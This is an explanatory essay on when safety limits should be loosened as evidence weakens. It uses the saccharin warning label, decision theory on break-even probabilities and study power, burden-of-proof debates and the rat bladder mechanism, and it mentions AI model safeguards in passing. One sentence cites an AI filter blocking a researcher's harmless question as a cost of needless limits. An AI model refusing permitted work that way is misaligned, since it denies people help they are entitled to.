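# Loosening safety limits when a hazard proves smaller than feared

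## What it means to loosen a safety limit, and on what grounds it is done

By 1977, experiments had shown that saccharin, an artificial sweetener, caused bladder tumours in rats. That November, the US Congress passed the *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act*, which required a health warning on foods that contained it. Congress repealed this requirement in December 2000, as Food Engineering reported in *Congress clears saccharin*, because research had by then persuaded most scientists that the rat tumours were not relevant to people.

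Many safety rules begin with an alarming result and little other evidence. Later research sometimes confirms the danger and sometimes suggests that people overestimated it. If it seems overestimated, someone has to decide what evidence is good enough to justify loosening the rule. That question is open again for US radiation standards, which the government has been reconsidering since 2025. It also arises for the most capable AI models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, whose restrictions were tightened and then loosened during 2026.

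The right safety limit depends on what people know, so a limit that is later loosened may still have been right when it was set. Kenneth Olden, who directed the federal institute that took saccharin off the US list of suspected carcinogens in 2000, still called the original listing "prudent", according to the Los Angeles Times in *Saccharin Deleted From U.S. List of Carcinogens*. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a study by Hansen and Tickner for the European Environment Agency, also defends the 1977 saccharin label, on the grounds that nobody at the time could have known that the effect was peculiar to rats.

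### Hazard, risk and margin

A safety limit is any rule that restricts exposure to a hazard or the use of a product or system. Examples include a maximum radiation dose, a ban on a food additive, a warning label, a restriction on who may use an AI model, and a filter that blocks some of its answers. A relaxation is a change that permits something the earlier limit forbade, or drops a duty it imposed. Some limits impose a duty without setting a number. For example, the radiation protection rule ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") requires employers to reduce doses as far below the legal maximum as is reasonable. Abolishing ALARA would therefore be a relaxation even if the legal maximum stayed the same.

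"Hazard" and "risk" mean nearly the same thing in ordinary speech, but specialists distinguish them. *Occupational Exposure as a Firefighter* (2023), from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), defines a cancer hazard as an agent capable of causing cancer, and a cancer risk as an estimate of how probable cancer is at a given level of exposure to that agent. The Swedish Chemicals Agency's *Hazard and risk assessment of chemicals* defines exposure as how, and in what concentration, a person comes into contact with a chemical. It sums up the relationship as "Hazard x Exposure = Risk". The formula isn't meant as literal multiplication, but it correctly shows that without exposure there is no risk, however severe the hazard.

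A danger can prove smaller than feared in two ways. The agent may be unable to cause the harm in people at all, which is what scientists concluded about saccharin. Or it may be able to, but hardly ever at the exposures people meet, which is the usual argument about very low doses of radiation. IARC addresses only whether the agent can cause the harm. It names hazards even where the risk looks low, and extrapolating to exposures below those researchers have studied is outside its remit. Knowing that a substance is on IARC's list therefore does little to settle whether a limit on tiny amounts of it is too strict.

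The last term is the safety margin, the range of probably harmless cases that a limit also covers so that it misses fewer harmful ones. Almost every limit has one, and its width depends mostly on how little the people who set the limit knew.

### Why a limit starts strict and outlives the ignorance behind it

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), which sets out how the European Union should act on dangers that science cannot yet measure, describes one way that uncertainty makes safety limits stricter. When scientists set an acceptable daily intake for a chemical, they apply a safety factor whose size depends on how uncertain the data are. To use invented numbers, suppose animals tolerate 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day without ill effect. A regulator with poor data might divide by 100 and allow people 1 milligram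 per kilogram, then divide by 10 instead and allow 10 once good human data are available. The limit is now ten times looser because the uncertainty has shrunk, even though nobody has found the chemical any less toxic than the animal data suggested.

A risk estimate usually multiplies several uncertain quantities, and a careful assessor may take a pessimistic value for each, so the caution compounds. *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2015), a critique of how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles uncertainty, cites work on the US Environmental Protection Agency, which has sometimes used the 95th percentile for one quantity after another. The resulting estimate lies beyond the 99th percentile of the actual distribution of risk. For example, suppose three independent quantities are equally uncertain and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Each 95th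 percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the median. Multiplying the three pessimistic values gives a result 1.645 × √3, or about 2.85, standard deviations above the median of the combined distribution. The chance that the true risk is higher is then roughly 1 in 450, though the assessor may think it is 1 in 20. The effect is larger when the quantities are more uncertain, because the 95th percentile of a well-known quantity is close to its median and using it barely raises the estimate.

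Fear of blame has the same effect. Viscusi and Zeckhauser ran a training course for FDA officials and asked them why they would not base decisions on their best estimate of an uncertain risk. The most common answer was that they did not want to be responsible for the next thalidomide, the morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects in Europe.

AI developers have set limits under similar ignorance. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers applied heightened safeguards to new models in 2025 after the models set off early-warning tests, or because they could not rule out that further testing would show a dangerous level of ability. If a safeguard was adopted because nobody could rule out the danger, a better test may be enough to remove the need for it.

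The European Commission calls precautionary measures provisional, but it ties them to the progress of science and not to a date. They stay in place as long as the data remain inconclusive and society considers the risk too high. If nobody does the research, nothing triggers a review. The Commission recognizes this danger and asks that research continue, but somebody has to pay for it, and a limit can itself prevent people from gathering the evidence. Viscusi and Zeckhauser observe that the only realistic way to learn about a new drug's rare side effects is often to let people use it and watch what happens.

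Demanding proof of complete safety before loosening a limit is a further obstacle, because it would keep the limit in place forever. No study can show that a risk is zero, even if it fails to distinguish the risk from zero. Agencies also dislike admitting past errors. Viscusi and Zeckhauser make this point about drugs left on sale after evidence of harm has mounted, but the same reluctance could plausibly protect an outdated restriction. Restrictions can persist even when the law provides a way to remove them. The 1977 Act allowed the health secretary to remove the saccharin label whenever that was necessary "to reflect the current state of knowledge", but the label lasted 23 years, until Congress removed it.

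### Four grounds for relaxing

Not every relaxation follows from good news about the hazard. Imagine a rule that lets factory workers spend no more than two hours a day near a certain solvent, and a government that raises the maximum to six. It could have any of four grounds:

1. The hazard turns out smaller: new studies show that the solvent damages the liver only at ten times the dose that doctors had assumed.
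2. Protection improves: the solvent is as toxic as ever, but factories now have hoods that draw the fumes away.
3. The limit costs too much: the estimate of harm has not moved, but the government decides that the lost production is worse.
4. Pressure mounts: a neighbouring country allows eight hours, and the factory owners threaten to move there.

Only the new liver studies are evidence about the hazard. The hoods change the exposure, and therefore the risk, but not the solvent itself. Deciding that the limit costs too much is a value judgement, and it can be a sound one. The European Commission calls the choice of an acceptable level of risk "an eminently political responsibility", and it wants decision-makers to examine the costs and benefits of both acting and doing nothing. Pressure from rivals or voters explains why a government acted, but it gives no reason to think the action was right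 unless it draws attention to a real cost.

Official explanations tend to combine these grounds. A minister might announce the six-hour rule by citing the latest science, modern ventilation and the need to keep industry competitive. Real cases can be nearly as mixed. In October 1988 AIDS activists staged a protest called Seize Control of the FDA, and two weeks later the agency announced a faster approval process for HIV drugs. Viscusi and Zeckhauser cite this as the most dramatic example of patients influencing the agency. The protesters had both pressured the agency and argued that people with a fatal disease lose more by waiting than other patients do, though nobody had discovered that the drugs were safer.

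Separating the grounds is useful because each can fail in a different way. If the six-hour rule is based on the liver studies, a better study could overturn it. If it is based on the hoods, someone has to check that they work, and a factory without them should keep the old limit. If it is based on cost, toxicologists cannot refute it, and the people to consult are the workers who will bear the extra risk. When a government gives all three reasons at once, it is hard to say later what would justify restoring the old limit.

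### The two errors, and who pays for them

Someone reviewing an old limit can mistakenly keep one that nobody needs or remove one that people do need. Statisticians call such errors "type I" and "type II", but these labels are confusing here because *The Australian experiment*, a study of how Australia chose which new surgical and diagnostic procedures to fund, assigns them the opposite way from Viscusi and Zeckhauser.

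A needless limit is closely related to what Hansen and Tickner call a regulatory false positive. They define this as a case in which regulators suspected a risk and acted on it, but later evidence shows with at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. Keeping the limit may be sensible until that evidence arrives, but it is an error afterward.

Keeping a needless limit and removing a needed one harm different people. A needless limit burdens the firms that must comply with it and everyone who would have benefited from what it forbids, such as a patient who never gets a drug or a researcher whose harmless question an AI filter blocks. Removing a needed limit hurts the people it protected, who may have no say in the change and gain nothing from it.

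Harm from wrongly removing a limit is often easier to trace than harm from wrongly keeping one. *The Australian experiment* makes this point about medical procedures. When an authority approves a harmful procedure, people can identify the victims and act to correct the error, but nobody can identify the patients whom a wrongly rejected procedure would have saved, so nothing prompts a correction. An experiment that Viscusi and Zeckhauser describe suggests how much this can influence a decision. It asked 91 US state judges to imagine running a drug company and to choose between two equally effective products. The old drug was known to kill 1 patient in 100,000. For the new one, the best estimate was 1 in 150,000, though some scientists thought the risk was zero and others thought it might be as high as 1 in 50,000. Of the judges, 57% kept the old drug. Among three million patients, that choice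 means 30 expected deaths instead of 20. The judges mostly attributed their choice to fear of lawsuits, which was reasonable because someone would be blamed for a death from the new drug, while the ten extra deaths from the old one would seem normal.

This pattern has two important exceptions. The first is slow harms. When the US government delisted saccharin, the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, objected that it could take as long as 40 years to tell whether the sweetener causes cancer in humans, the Los Angeles Times reported. Extra cancers decades later would be mixed in with all the others, and their victims would be as anonymous as patients who never received a drug. By then it would also be too late to help them by reducing their exposure. The second exception is benefits people already have, because a lost benefit goes unnoticed mainly when nobody has enjoyed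 it yet. When the FDA tried to ban saccharin in 1977, consumers who faced losing their diet sodas protested, and Congress blocked the ban.

Scholars disagree about which error regulators fear more. Viscusi and Zeckhauser think the FDA worries far too much about approving something harmful. Hansen and Tickner think environmental and health agencies worry too much about false alarms, and add that over-regulation may be caught quickly and affect relatively few people. Both could be right about the agencies they have in mind. A new drug stays off the market until the FDA acts, whereas many chemicals stay on the market until an agency acts, and that agency must expect a fight with the manufacturers. In each case, doing nothing is easier. Once a limit is in force, doing nothing means keeping it, so keeping a needless limit is probably the more likely error, at least where no powerful group is pushing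 for a change.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Several kinds of evidence can support loosening a limit, and they bear on different questions. Animal experiments and research into how a substance does biological damage concern the hazard itself. Researchers can do this work while the limit stays in force, but someone must then infer the effect on people from the results in animals. Studies of exposed people avoid that step, but the people studied often received much larger doses than the limit allows, and a small effect is hard to distinguish from ordinary illness. Evaluators of an AI model measure what it can do in an artificial setting and must infer what a malicious user could do with it outside that setting.

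Other evidence concerns the limit more than the hazard. Experience with a rule can show what it costs and whether people apply it sensibly, but a rule can be clumsy and expensive even when the danger is real. A long record without accidents is harder to interpret, because the limit was in force throughout and may be why there were none. A controlled trial addresses this problem by lifting the restriction for randomly chosen participants, keeping it for the rest, and counting the harm in both groups. This is feasible only where the harm shows up soon enough to count and is mild or rare enough for the trial to be ethical. The results of past relaxations are the most indirect evidence, because they concern other hazards and other rules. They help mainly by showing how often regulators were wrong when they felt sure that a limit could be removed.

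## How much evidence a relaxation needs: the decision theory

How sure a regulator should be that a hazard is small before loosening a limit on it depends on how bad a mistake would be. The philosopher Richard Rudner made this point about scientific hypotheses in 1953, and decision theorists have since turned it into a formula. Vlek (2009) derives the formula in *A Precautionary-Principled Approach Towards Uncertain Risks*, using the case of an unattended suitcase on a Dutch train.

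### The break-even probability

To keep things simple, assume that only two things can be true. Either the hazard is as large as people feared when they set the limit, or it is too small to matter. Let p be the probability that it is as large as feared. Let L be the net loss from loosening the limit if it is, and B the net gain from loosening if it isn't. Both compare loosening the limit with keeping it. The expected gain from loosening is then

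(1 − p) × B − p × L

which is positive whenever

p < B / (B + L).

The threshold for p, the probability of the danger, depends only on the ratio of L to B. If a wrong relaxation would do as much harm as a right one would do good, loosening is worthwhile once p falls below 50%. If it would do 99 times as much harm, p has to fall below 1%.

In Vlek's example, a railway authority must decide whether to stop all trains between Amsterdam and The Hague because of a suitcase that might hold a bomb. Vlek scores the outcomes from 0 to 100. Running the trains scores 100 if the suitcase is harmless and 0 if it holds a bomb, while stopping them scores 60 if it is harmless and 80 if it holds a bomb. Running the trains therefore gains 40 points if the suitcase is harmless and loses 80 if it holds a bomb, so the break-even probability of a bomb is 40/120, or one third. If the chance of a bomb is 20%, the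 trains should run. Many people would find this shocking, presumably because they think an explosion is much worse than these scores imply. On a fixed scale, making the explosion worse pushes the other three scores closer together, so Vlek changes the 60 and 80 to 90 and 95. The break-even probability drops to 10/105, or about 9.5%, and the authority should now stop the trains, even though the chance of a bomb is still 20%. Similarly, two regulators can agree about every study of a chemical and still disagree about whether to loosen the limit on it, because they score the outcomes differently.

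The formula's thresholds can also be expressed as legal standards of proof. Vlek reproduces Charles Weiss's scale, which puts "preponderance of the evidence" at a probability of 50–67% and "beyond a reasonable doubt" at more than 99%. A preponderance of evidence that the hazard is small is enough to justify loosening when L equals B, but the regulator needs proof beyond a reasonable doubt when L is 99 times B.

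### What a study that finds nothing is worth

In the harder case, L is 99 times B, and the evidence has to bring p below 1%. If experts initially put p at 20%, the odds that the hazard is large are 1 to 4, and they have to fall below 1 to 99. To update the odds with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the regulator works out how likely a study's result would be if the hazard were small and divides that by how likely it would be if the hazard were large. The odds are then divided by this ratio. Getting from 1 to 4 down to 1 to 99 takes a ratio of 99/4, or about 25.

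How much evidence a study provides when it finds no effect depends on its statistical power and its false-alarm rate. Power is the chance that the study detects the effect if the hazard is as large as feared. The false-alarm rate is the chance that it reports an effect when there is none, which researchers usually set at 5%. A study with 95% power would find nothing 5% of the time if the hazard were large and 95% of the time if it were small, so finding nothing multiplies the odds that the hazard is small rather than large by 0.95/0.05 = 19. A study with 30% power would miss a large hazard 70% of the time, so finding nothing multiplies those odds by only 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4.

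The table gives the results for four levels of power, with a false-alarm rate of 5% and p starting at 20%.

| Power | Factor if the study finds nothing | New p | Factor if the study finds an effect | New p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 1.3% | 19 | 83% |
| 80% | 4.8 | 5% | 16 | 80% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 12% | 10 | 71% |
| 30% | 1.4 | 16% | 6 | 60% |

A finding of "no effect" therefore means little until the researchers state the power of their study, because small studies provide much weaker evidence against a hazard than for one. A null result from the weakest study in the table barely changes p, while a positive result triples it.

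A study's power always refers to an effect of a particular size. The same study might have a 95% chance of detecting a doubling of the cancer rate but only a 30% chance of detecting a rise of one fifth. If it finds no effect, a doubling becomes very unlikely, but the smaller rise remains almost as plausible as before. This is a serious problem for low doses of radiation, where the suspected effect is so small that only an enormous study could detect it. The value of an accident-free record as evidence likewise depends on how likely an accident would have been if the danger were real.

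Even the best study in the table leaves p slightly too high. Weaker studies can make up the difference if they are independent, but it takes many of them. Eleven studies with 30% power that all found nothing would supply a combined factor of about 29. But if the hazard is small, there is a 43% chance that at least one of the eleven gives a false positive. And if they all rely on the same faulty records of who was exposed, together they provide evidence closer to that of one study than of eleven.

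A regulator deciding whether to commission research should ask whether any possible result would change the decision. Here a single study with 95% power could not, because the limit would stay in place even if the study found nothing. Two such studies could, because p would be below 0.1% if both found nothing, and there is a 72% chance of that. Averaged over all possible results, the pair is worth about two thirds of B, before subtracting the cost of the research. If the regulator will only ever pay for one study, the money is wasted as far as this decision goes. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) describes a similar situation in medicine, where a doctor can treat a patient, withhold treatment or order a test first. Testing makes sense only if the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. Outside that range, the doctor should decide without testing.

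Researchers can also gain power without recruiting more people by counting weaker signals as alarms. Vlek explains the trade-off with signal detection theory. A more lenient criterion catches more real dangers but raises more false alarms. If the data follow a bell curve and the test checks only for harm, accepting a false-alarm rate of 20% would raise the power of the weakest study in the table from 30% to about 61%. Finding no harm would then multiply the odds of safety by about 2. Todt and Luján (2014), in *Analyzing Precautionary Regulation*, describe a dispute over such methods. Academic scientists mainly try to avoid false alarms, while some precautionary methods are designed to avoid missing a danger. Critics object that false alarms also do serious harm. That is true, but when L is many times B, a study used to justify loosening a limit should be designed mainly to avoid missing a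 danger.

### When waiting has a value of its own

So far the regulator has had to decide once and for all. In practice it can often wait for better information, and the case for waiting is stronger if a relaxation could not be undone. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked this out for environmental decisions, as did Claude Henry in the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model with a tract of wild land that someone could develop now or later. An owner who leaves the land wild can still develop it after learning more about what each use is worth, but an owner who develops it now cannot reverse that decision if the land turns out to be worth more wild.

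Safety limits can be treated in the same way. Imagine that loosening a certain limit would gain $10 million a year if the hazard is small and lose $40 million a year if it is large. The break-even probability is 10/50, or 20%. Experts put p at 15%, so the basic rule favours loosening. But a study that will settle the matter is due in a year, and only two years are at stake. The regulator has three possible courses:

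- It loosens now and can never go back. Each year brings an expected gain of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 40 = $2.5 million, which makes $5 million over the two years.
- It waits a year, and loosens only if the study shows that the hazard is small. It gains nothing in the first year and an expected 0.85 × 10 = $8.5 million in the second.
- It loosens now, and restores the limit after a year if the study brings bad news. The first year brings $2.5 million and the second $8.5 million, so the total is $11 million.

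With these numbers, waiting is better than an irreversible relaxation, even though p is below the original break-even point of 20%. An irreversible relaxation now would be justified only if p were below about 11%. But a relaxation that the regulator can reverse is better than either, and the 20% threshold still applies to it.

Economists call the benefit of learning before committing "quasi-option value". In Fisher's model, it is the expected payoff from choosing the better second-period option after the news arrives, minus the expected payoff from choosing the option that looks better now. In the example, these payoffs are $8.5 million and $2.5 million, so the chance to learn is worth $6 million to a regulator that keeps the limit for the first year. Fisher shows that this value is never negative, since people who have learned something can still do what they would have done anyway. It also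 doesn't depend on risk aversion. However, waiting is worthwhile only if this value exceeds what the regulator gives up by waiting, and it won't when p is very low.

The argument for waiting depends on an opportunity to learn as well as on irreversibility, as the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, points out. If nobody is doing the research, the regulator will know no more next year than it does now, and waiting only postpones the benefit of loosening the limit. Where the knowledge can come only from loosening, as with a new drug's rare side effects, a regulator that waits for it could wait forever. A small, reversible relaxation may be the way to learn with the least loss.

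A government can restore a loosened limit within weeks, but it can't cure the cancers that people developed in the meantime. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives examples of damage that outlasts its cause, such as greenhouse gases that stay in the atmosphere for centuries. When a harm takes decades to appear, the third course above may not be available in practice, because evidence of the harm would arrive long after the damage was done.

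The limit itself can also do lasting harm. Suppose the factory that would benefit from the relaxation will close for good unless the limit changes this year. Waiting is now worth nothing, because the factory will be gone by the time the study is finished. Even an irrevocable relaxation, worth $5 million, is better. More generally, the OECD says that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the damage it prevents, for example when firms must buy equipment that has only one use.

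The value of waiting depends on whether today's decision removes a choice that people would want later, so not every permanent loss counts toward it. Sunstein notes that all losses are irreversible in one sense, because time runs in only one direction. If an oil project starts five years late, nobody gets the oil when they would otherwise have had it. A patient who dies this year for lack of a drug is a far graver example. Such losses belong in B, where they can be large enough to justify loosening at once.

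### Who has to prove what

Disputes about the burden of proof are partly about what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, and partly about who pays for more of it. Supporters of the precautionary principle usually put both burdens on whoever wants to do the risky thing. In 1998, a meeting of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued the Wingspread Declaration, which assigns the burden to "the proponent of the activity, rather than the public". For a limit already in force, this means whoever wants to loosen it must supply the evidence.

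The European Commission takes a more moderate position in its 2000 statement. Where the law requires approval before sale, as with drugs and pesticides, companies must do the research, and a product counts as hazardous until they have done it. Elsewhere the Commission would shift the burden of proof to companies only case by case. One reason for shifting it is to give the businesses that stand to profit a chance to pay for the missing research. The Commission also wants authorities to review precautionary measures regularly as science develops. A measure should last only while the data are inconclusive *and* society considers the risk too high, so a government could relax a limit without conclusive data if its citizens decided to accept the remaining risk. The Commission also describes a World Trade Organization agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, which lets countries restrict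 imports on incomplete evidence but requires them to seek better evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time. The Commission reads this to mean that governments should not use tight budgets or other political priorities to excuse long delays.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the stricter versions of the precautionary principle, argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that forbidding any action that might cause serious harm would forbid everything, including doing nothing. Slow drug approval protects patients from bad drugs but also deprives them of good ones. Banning nuclear power may mean burning more coal. Sunstein also discusses a US plan to cut the permitted level of arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion, which would cost more than $200 million a year and might save over a hundred lives a year, or as few as five.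 The head of the Environmental Protection Agency feared that the cost would close some water companies and drive their customers to private wells with even more arsenic. In a decision about loosening a limit, L and B must therefore include the limit's side effects as well as the harm it targets. Sunstein does not object to weak versions of the principle, which say only that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, and he calls the Commission's statement generally sensible.

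Defenders of precaution reply that having risks on both sides doesn't make them equal. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing*, a blog post from a US advocacy group, compares offshore oil drilling with saving energy and argues that only drilling risks a catastrophe. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks risks on both sides are reason enough to deregulate. But it doesn't justify the strict principle, because someone still has to compare the two risks to know that they are unequal. Vlek, writing in support of precaution, reaches much the same view. The right standard for a risky activity depends on how bad each mistake would be, not on a fixed presumption of guilt or innocence. Vlek would still ask more of the activity's proponent when the threat is grave and the proponent can easily obtain the data.

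One could also argue that evidence good enough to tighten a limit should be good enough, when it points the other way, to loosen it. Sunstein suggests something similar, that governments match their response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence a restriction. A government applying this in reverse would replace a ban with a warning as the evidence of harm weakened, and drop the warning if it weakened further.

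The formula supports part of the symmetry argument, because the same break-even probability applies in both directions. Suppose L is again 99 times B, and a substance's p starts at 0.1%. A study with 95% power finds an effect, which multiplies the odds by 19 and raises p to 1.9%, so the regulator imposes a limit. A second study of the same design finds nothing and returns p to 0.1%. If nothing else has changed, the regulator should remove the limit, and demanding more evidence would be a double standard.

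But matching the strength of the original evidence can take more than one study. If both studies had only 30% power, the alarm would have multiplied the odds by 6, while a finding of nothing would divide them by only 1.4. It would take six studies that found nothing to cancel one alarm, even if all seven were equally well done. So when the studies are small, the fact that one was enough to impose a limit doesn't mean that one is enough to lift it. The same is true if other evidence pointed to danger from the start. If p was 20% when the regulator acted, discrediting one alarming study might bring it down to 10%, which is still ten times too high.

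L and B can also change once a limit is in force. Firms that have bought cleaner equipment don't get their money back when the limit ends, so they gain less from a relaxation than they would have gained from never facing the limit. If that halves B, the break-even probability drops from 1% to about 0.5%. If p falls between these values, the regulator should neither impose a new limit nor remove an existing one. This is a legitimate reason to treat an old limit differently from a new proposal, but it depends on how much of the cost firms have already paid, which would need to be checked. Courts reviewing the repeal of a rule apply their own legal standards.

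### When nobody knows the numbers

The values of p, L and B may all be unknown, and a calculation with invented inputs can make a guess look like a finding. The result is also very sensitive to these inputs. If L could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000 times B, the break-even probability could be anywhere from 9% down to 0.1%. The calculation also assumes that the hazard is either large or small, when the truth may lie in between.

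Decision theorists have rules for choosing without probabilities. The most cautious, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In Vlek's first version of the suitcase example, the worst score is 0 if the trains run and 60 if they stop, so they stop, however harmless the suitcase looks. As a rule for loosening limits, this amounts to demanding proof of complete safety, and no evidence short of that would count. A milder rule is to work out each option's expected result under each probability that experts suggest, then choose the option whose lowest expected result is best. Say that L is 99 times B and credible estimates of p range from 0.2% to 3%. The limit stays, because loosening would be a mistake if the most worried expert were right. But under this rule evidence can change the decision, since a result that supplied a factor of just over 3 would bring even that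 expert below the 1% threshold. Vlek points out that logic alone doesn't require people to be pessimistic or optimistic when they lack probabilities, so choosing between such rules is a value judgement.

Expected values may also not reflect what people want. Sunstein offers a choice between losing $20 for certain and a 1% chance of losing $1,980. The gamble costs slightly less on average, but most people would rather lose the $20, which is why they buy insurance. If the public feels the same way about disasters, L should be larger than the average number of deaths alone would justify.

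People who disagree about L, B and the starting value of p can still agree that a study with 30% power has shown very little, because how strongly its result favours a small hazard over a large one doesn't depend on any of the three. The formula can also be used to find how large L can be, relative to B, before loosening stops being justified. Someone who thinks that p is 5% should support loosening only if L is less than 19 times B. A regulator who can't say whether L is 15 or 25 times B may still be quite sure when it is closer to 2 times, or to 2,000, and that would be enough to decide.

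## Animal experiments and biological mechanism: the saccharin warning label

The case against saccharin began in the 1970s, when three laboratories found bladder tumours in rats given the sweetener. Other researchers then spent two decades working out how saccharin produced the tumours, and the case for clearing it began with that research in rats.

### The rat studies, the Delaney clause and the 1977 compromise

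All three laboratories used a two-generation design. They put young rats on a diet containing sodium saccharin, the salt used in diet drinks, then bred them and kept the offspring on the same diet for about two years. The offspring were exposed to saccharin in the womb, in their mothers' milk and in their own food. *Evidence on the Carcinogenicity of Sodium Saccharin* (Krowech, Faust and colleagues, 2002), a review for the State of California, gives the results for male offspring. In a 1973 study by the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation, 7 of 20 males on a 5% saccharin diet developed bladder cancer. In the FDA's study, 6 of 23 males had bladder tumours at 7.5%. In a Canadian government study of 1977, 8 of 45 had bladder cancer at 5%. The control groups in these comparisons had no such tumours.

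A rat on a 5% saccharin diet gets about 2,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, if it eats 4% of its weight in food. People average less than 1 milligram per kilogram, according to IARC's *Saccharin and Its Salts* (1999). News On 6's *Saccharin Dropped From Cancer List* repeats a comparison of the rats' dose to drinking 800 cans of diet soda a day for life. But toxicologists have good reason to use huge doses, because they can afford to test only small groups of animals. If a chemical gives tumours to 1% of rats, a group of 50 has a 60% chance of showing none. The same rate among 200 million people would mean two million cancers.

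Under the Delaney clause, part of a 1958 US law on food additives, no additive counts as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals, regardless of how much people eat or how the cancer arises. The FDA used the 1958 law to ban cyclamates, another family of sweeteners, in 1970. In April 1977, after the Canadian results, it proposed to ban saccharin in foods and diet drinks. It would still have allowed saccharin as a table-top sweetener if someone could demonstrate a medical benefit.

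The historian Carolyn de la Peña told the Los Angeles Times in *Saccharin's mostly sweet following* that a million people wrote letters of protest. The Calorie Control Council, which represents makers of diet food and drink, had run advertisements encouraging people to write. In November Congress suspended any ban for two years while research continued, and later extended the suspension several times. Meanwhile, packages of products containing saccharin had to carry a warning that the product "may be hazardous to your health" and that saccharin caused cancer in laboratory animals. Shops that sold them also had to display a notice.

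Congress had no new evidence that saccharin was harmless, but it chose a weaker response because the public found a ban too burdensome. Federal scientists still took the rat tumours seriously. In 1981 the National Toxicology Program, which publishes the official US list of carcinogens, classified saccharin as "reasonably anticipated to be a human carcinogen". It based this on sufficient evidence from animals, according to its *Agents, Substances, Mixtures, or Exposure Circumstances Delisted from Report on Carcinogens*.

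A much larger rat study, which Schoenig and colleagues published in 1985, confirmed the effect and showed how it varied with dose. These are the results for male offspring, counting benign and malignant bladder tumours together:

| Sodium saccharin in the diet | Rats examined | Rats with tumours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 324 | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 658 | 5 | 0.8% |
| 3% | 472 | 8 | 1.7% |
| 4% | 189 | 12 | 6.3% |
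| 5% | 120 | 15 | 12.5% |
| 6.25% | 120 | 20 | 16.7% |
| 7.5% | 118 | 37 | 31% |

The risk rises much faster than the dose. If risk were proportional to dose, the result at 7.5% would imply tumours in about 4% of rats at the 1% dose, five times as many as the researchers found. This suggests a process that starts only at high doses, but it doesn't prove the 1% dose harmless. The five tumours at that dose could be due to chance. If saccharin had no effect there, all five would still occur in the larger group about 13% of the time.

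Schoenig and colleagues also varied the timing of exposure. None of the 122 males exposed to saccharin only in the womb had bladder tumours, compared with 12 of the 120 exposed from birth onwards. The weeks after birth were important to saccharin's effect on the bladder, whatever the mechanism.

### From a salt in the diet to a tumour in the bladder

Many carcinogens damage DNA, either directly or after the body turns them into something more reactive. Saccharin didn't seem to do either. The body excretes it unchanged, and researchers found no saccharin bound to DNA in rat livers or bladders.

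A better clue came in 1986, when Hasegawa and Cohen fed rats either sodium saccharin or saccharin in its acid form. Both groups had about the same concentration of saccharin in their urine. But after ten weeks, 0.55% of the bladder lining cells in the sodium group were copying their DNA, a sign of coming division. In the acid group the figure was 0.07%, about the same as in rats that ate no saccharin. Evidently the saccharin molecule alone was not enough to make the cells multiply.

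The explanation that IARC accepted in 1999 runs as follows:

1. A rat eats a diet containing several per cent sodium saccharin, which changes the composition of its urine.
2. Rat urine contains a lot of calcium phosphate and protein. If it is not too acidic (pH 6.5 or higher), the calcium phosphate comes out of solution and forms a gritty precipitate.
3. The precipitate injures the cells that line the bladder.
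4. The surviving cells divide to repair the damage.
5. Every division carries a small risk of an error in copying DNA. After many months of injury and regrowth, some cells have collected enough errors to form a tumour.

This would also explain why early exposure matters so much. Ellwein and Cohen calculated that about a third of all cell divisions in a rat's bladder lining happen in the first three weeks of life, so anything that speeds up division during that period has a large effect.

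Cohen and colleagues tested part of this sequence in 1991. They gave male rats a known bladder carcinogen for six weeks and then one of several diets for 72 weeks. Some of the results were:

| Diet after the carcinogen | Rats with bladder cancer |
|---|---|
| Ordinary food | 12 of 39 |
| 5% sodium saccharin | 38 of 39 |
| 5% sodium saccharin with ammonium chloride | 11 of 40 |
| 4.2% acid saccharin | 19 of 40 |
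| 5.2% calcium saccharin | 21 of 40 |
| 5.2% calcium saccharin with table salt | 34 of 40 |
| 5% sodium ascorbate | 30 of 40 |

Ammonium chloride makes urine acidic, and adding it eliminated the effect of sodium saccharin. Adding table salt, which supplies sodium, made calcium saccharin more harmful. Sodium ascorbate, a salt of vitamin C, contains no saccharin but still raised the cancer rate well above that of rats on ordinary food. One would expect these results if the harm came from changes in the urine rather than from saccharin itself.

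The same group later found the precipitate in the urine of rats soon after dosing began, and it persisted for as long as the dosing did. It did not form in acidic urine, and calcium phosphate killed rat bladder cells in a dish. Males of one strain, which lack a urinary protein thought to help the precipitate form, showed no extra cell division after eight weeks on 5% sodium saccharin.

People also excrete calcium phosphate, and their urine is sometimes above pH 6.5. According to IARC, only the rat appears to combine that pH with high levels of calcium phosphate and protein in highly concentrated urine. The National Toxicology Program's account is slightly different and associates tumours with urine that has become less concentrated. Both could be right if rat urine is still more concentrated than human urine after saccharin has diluted it.

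It would be unethical to test the theory by feeding people the equivalent dose, about 140 grams of saccharin a day for an adult, so the nearest substitute is other animals. Mice, hamsters and guinea pigs on a 5% diet for 20 weeks showed no extra cell division in the bladder. Takayama and colleagues gave 20 monkeys saccharin five days a week from birth, some of them for 24 years, and found neither tumours nor precipitate. But the monkeys' dose was only 25 milligrams per kilogram, a sixteenth of what rats got from the 1% diet, and rats might well have stayed healthy at that dose too.

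### Gaps in the explanation

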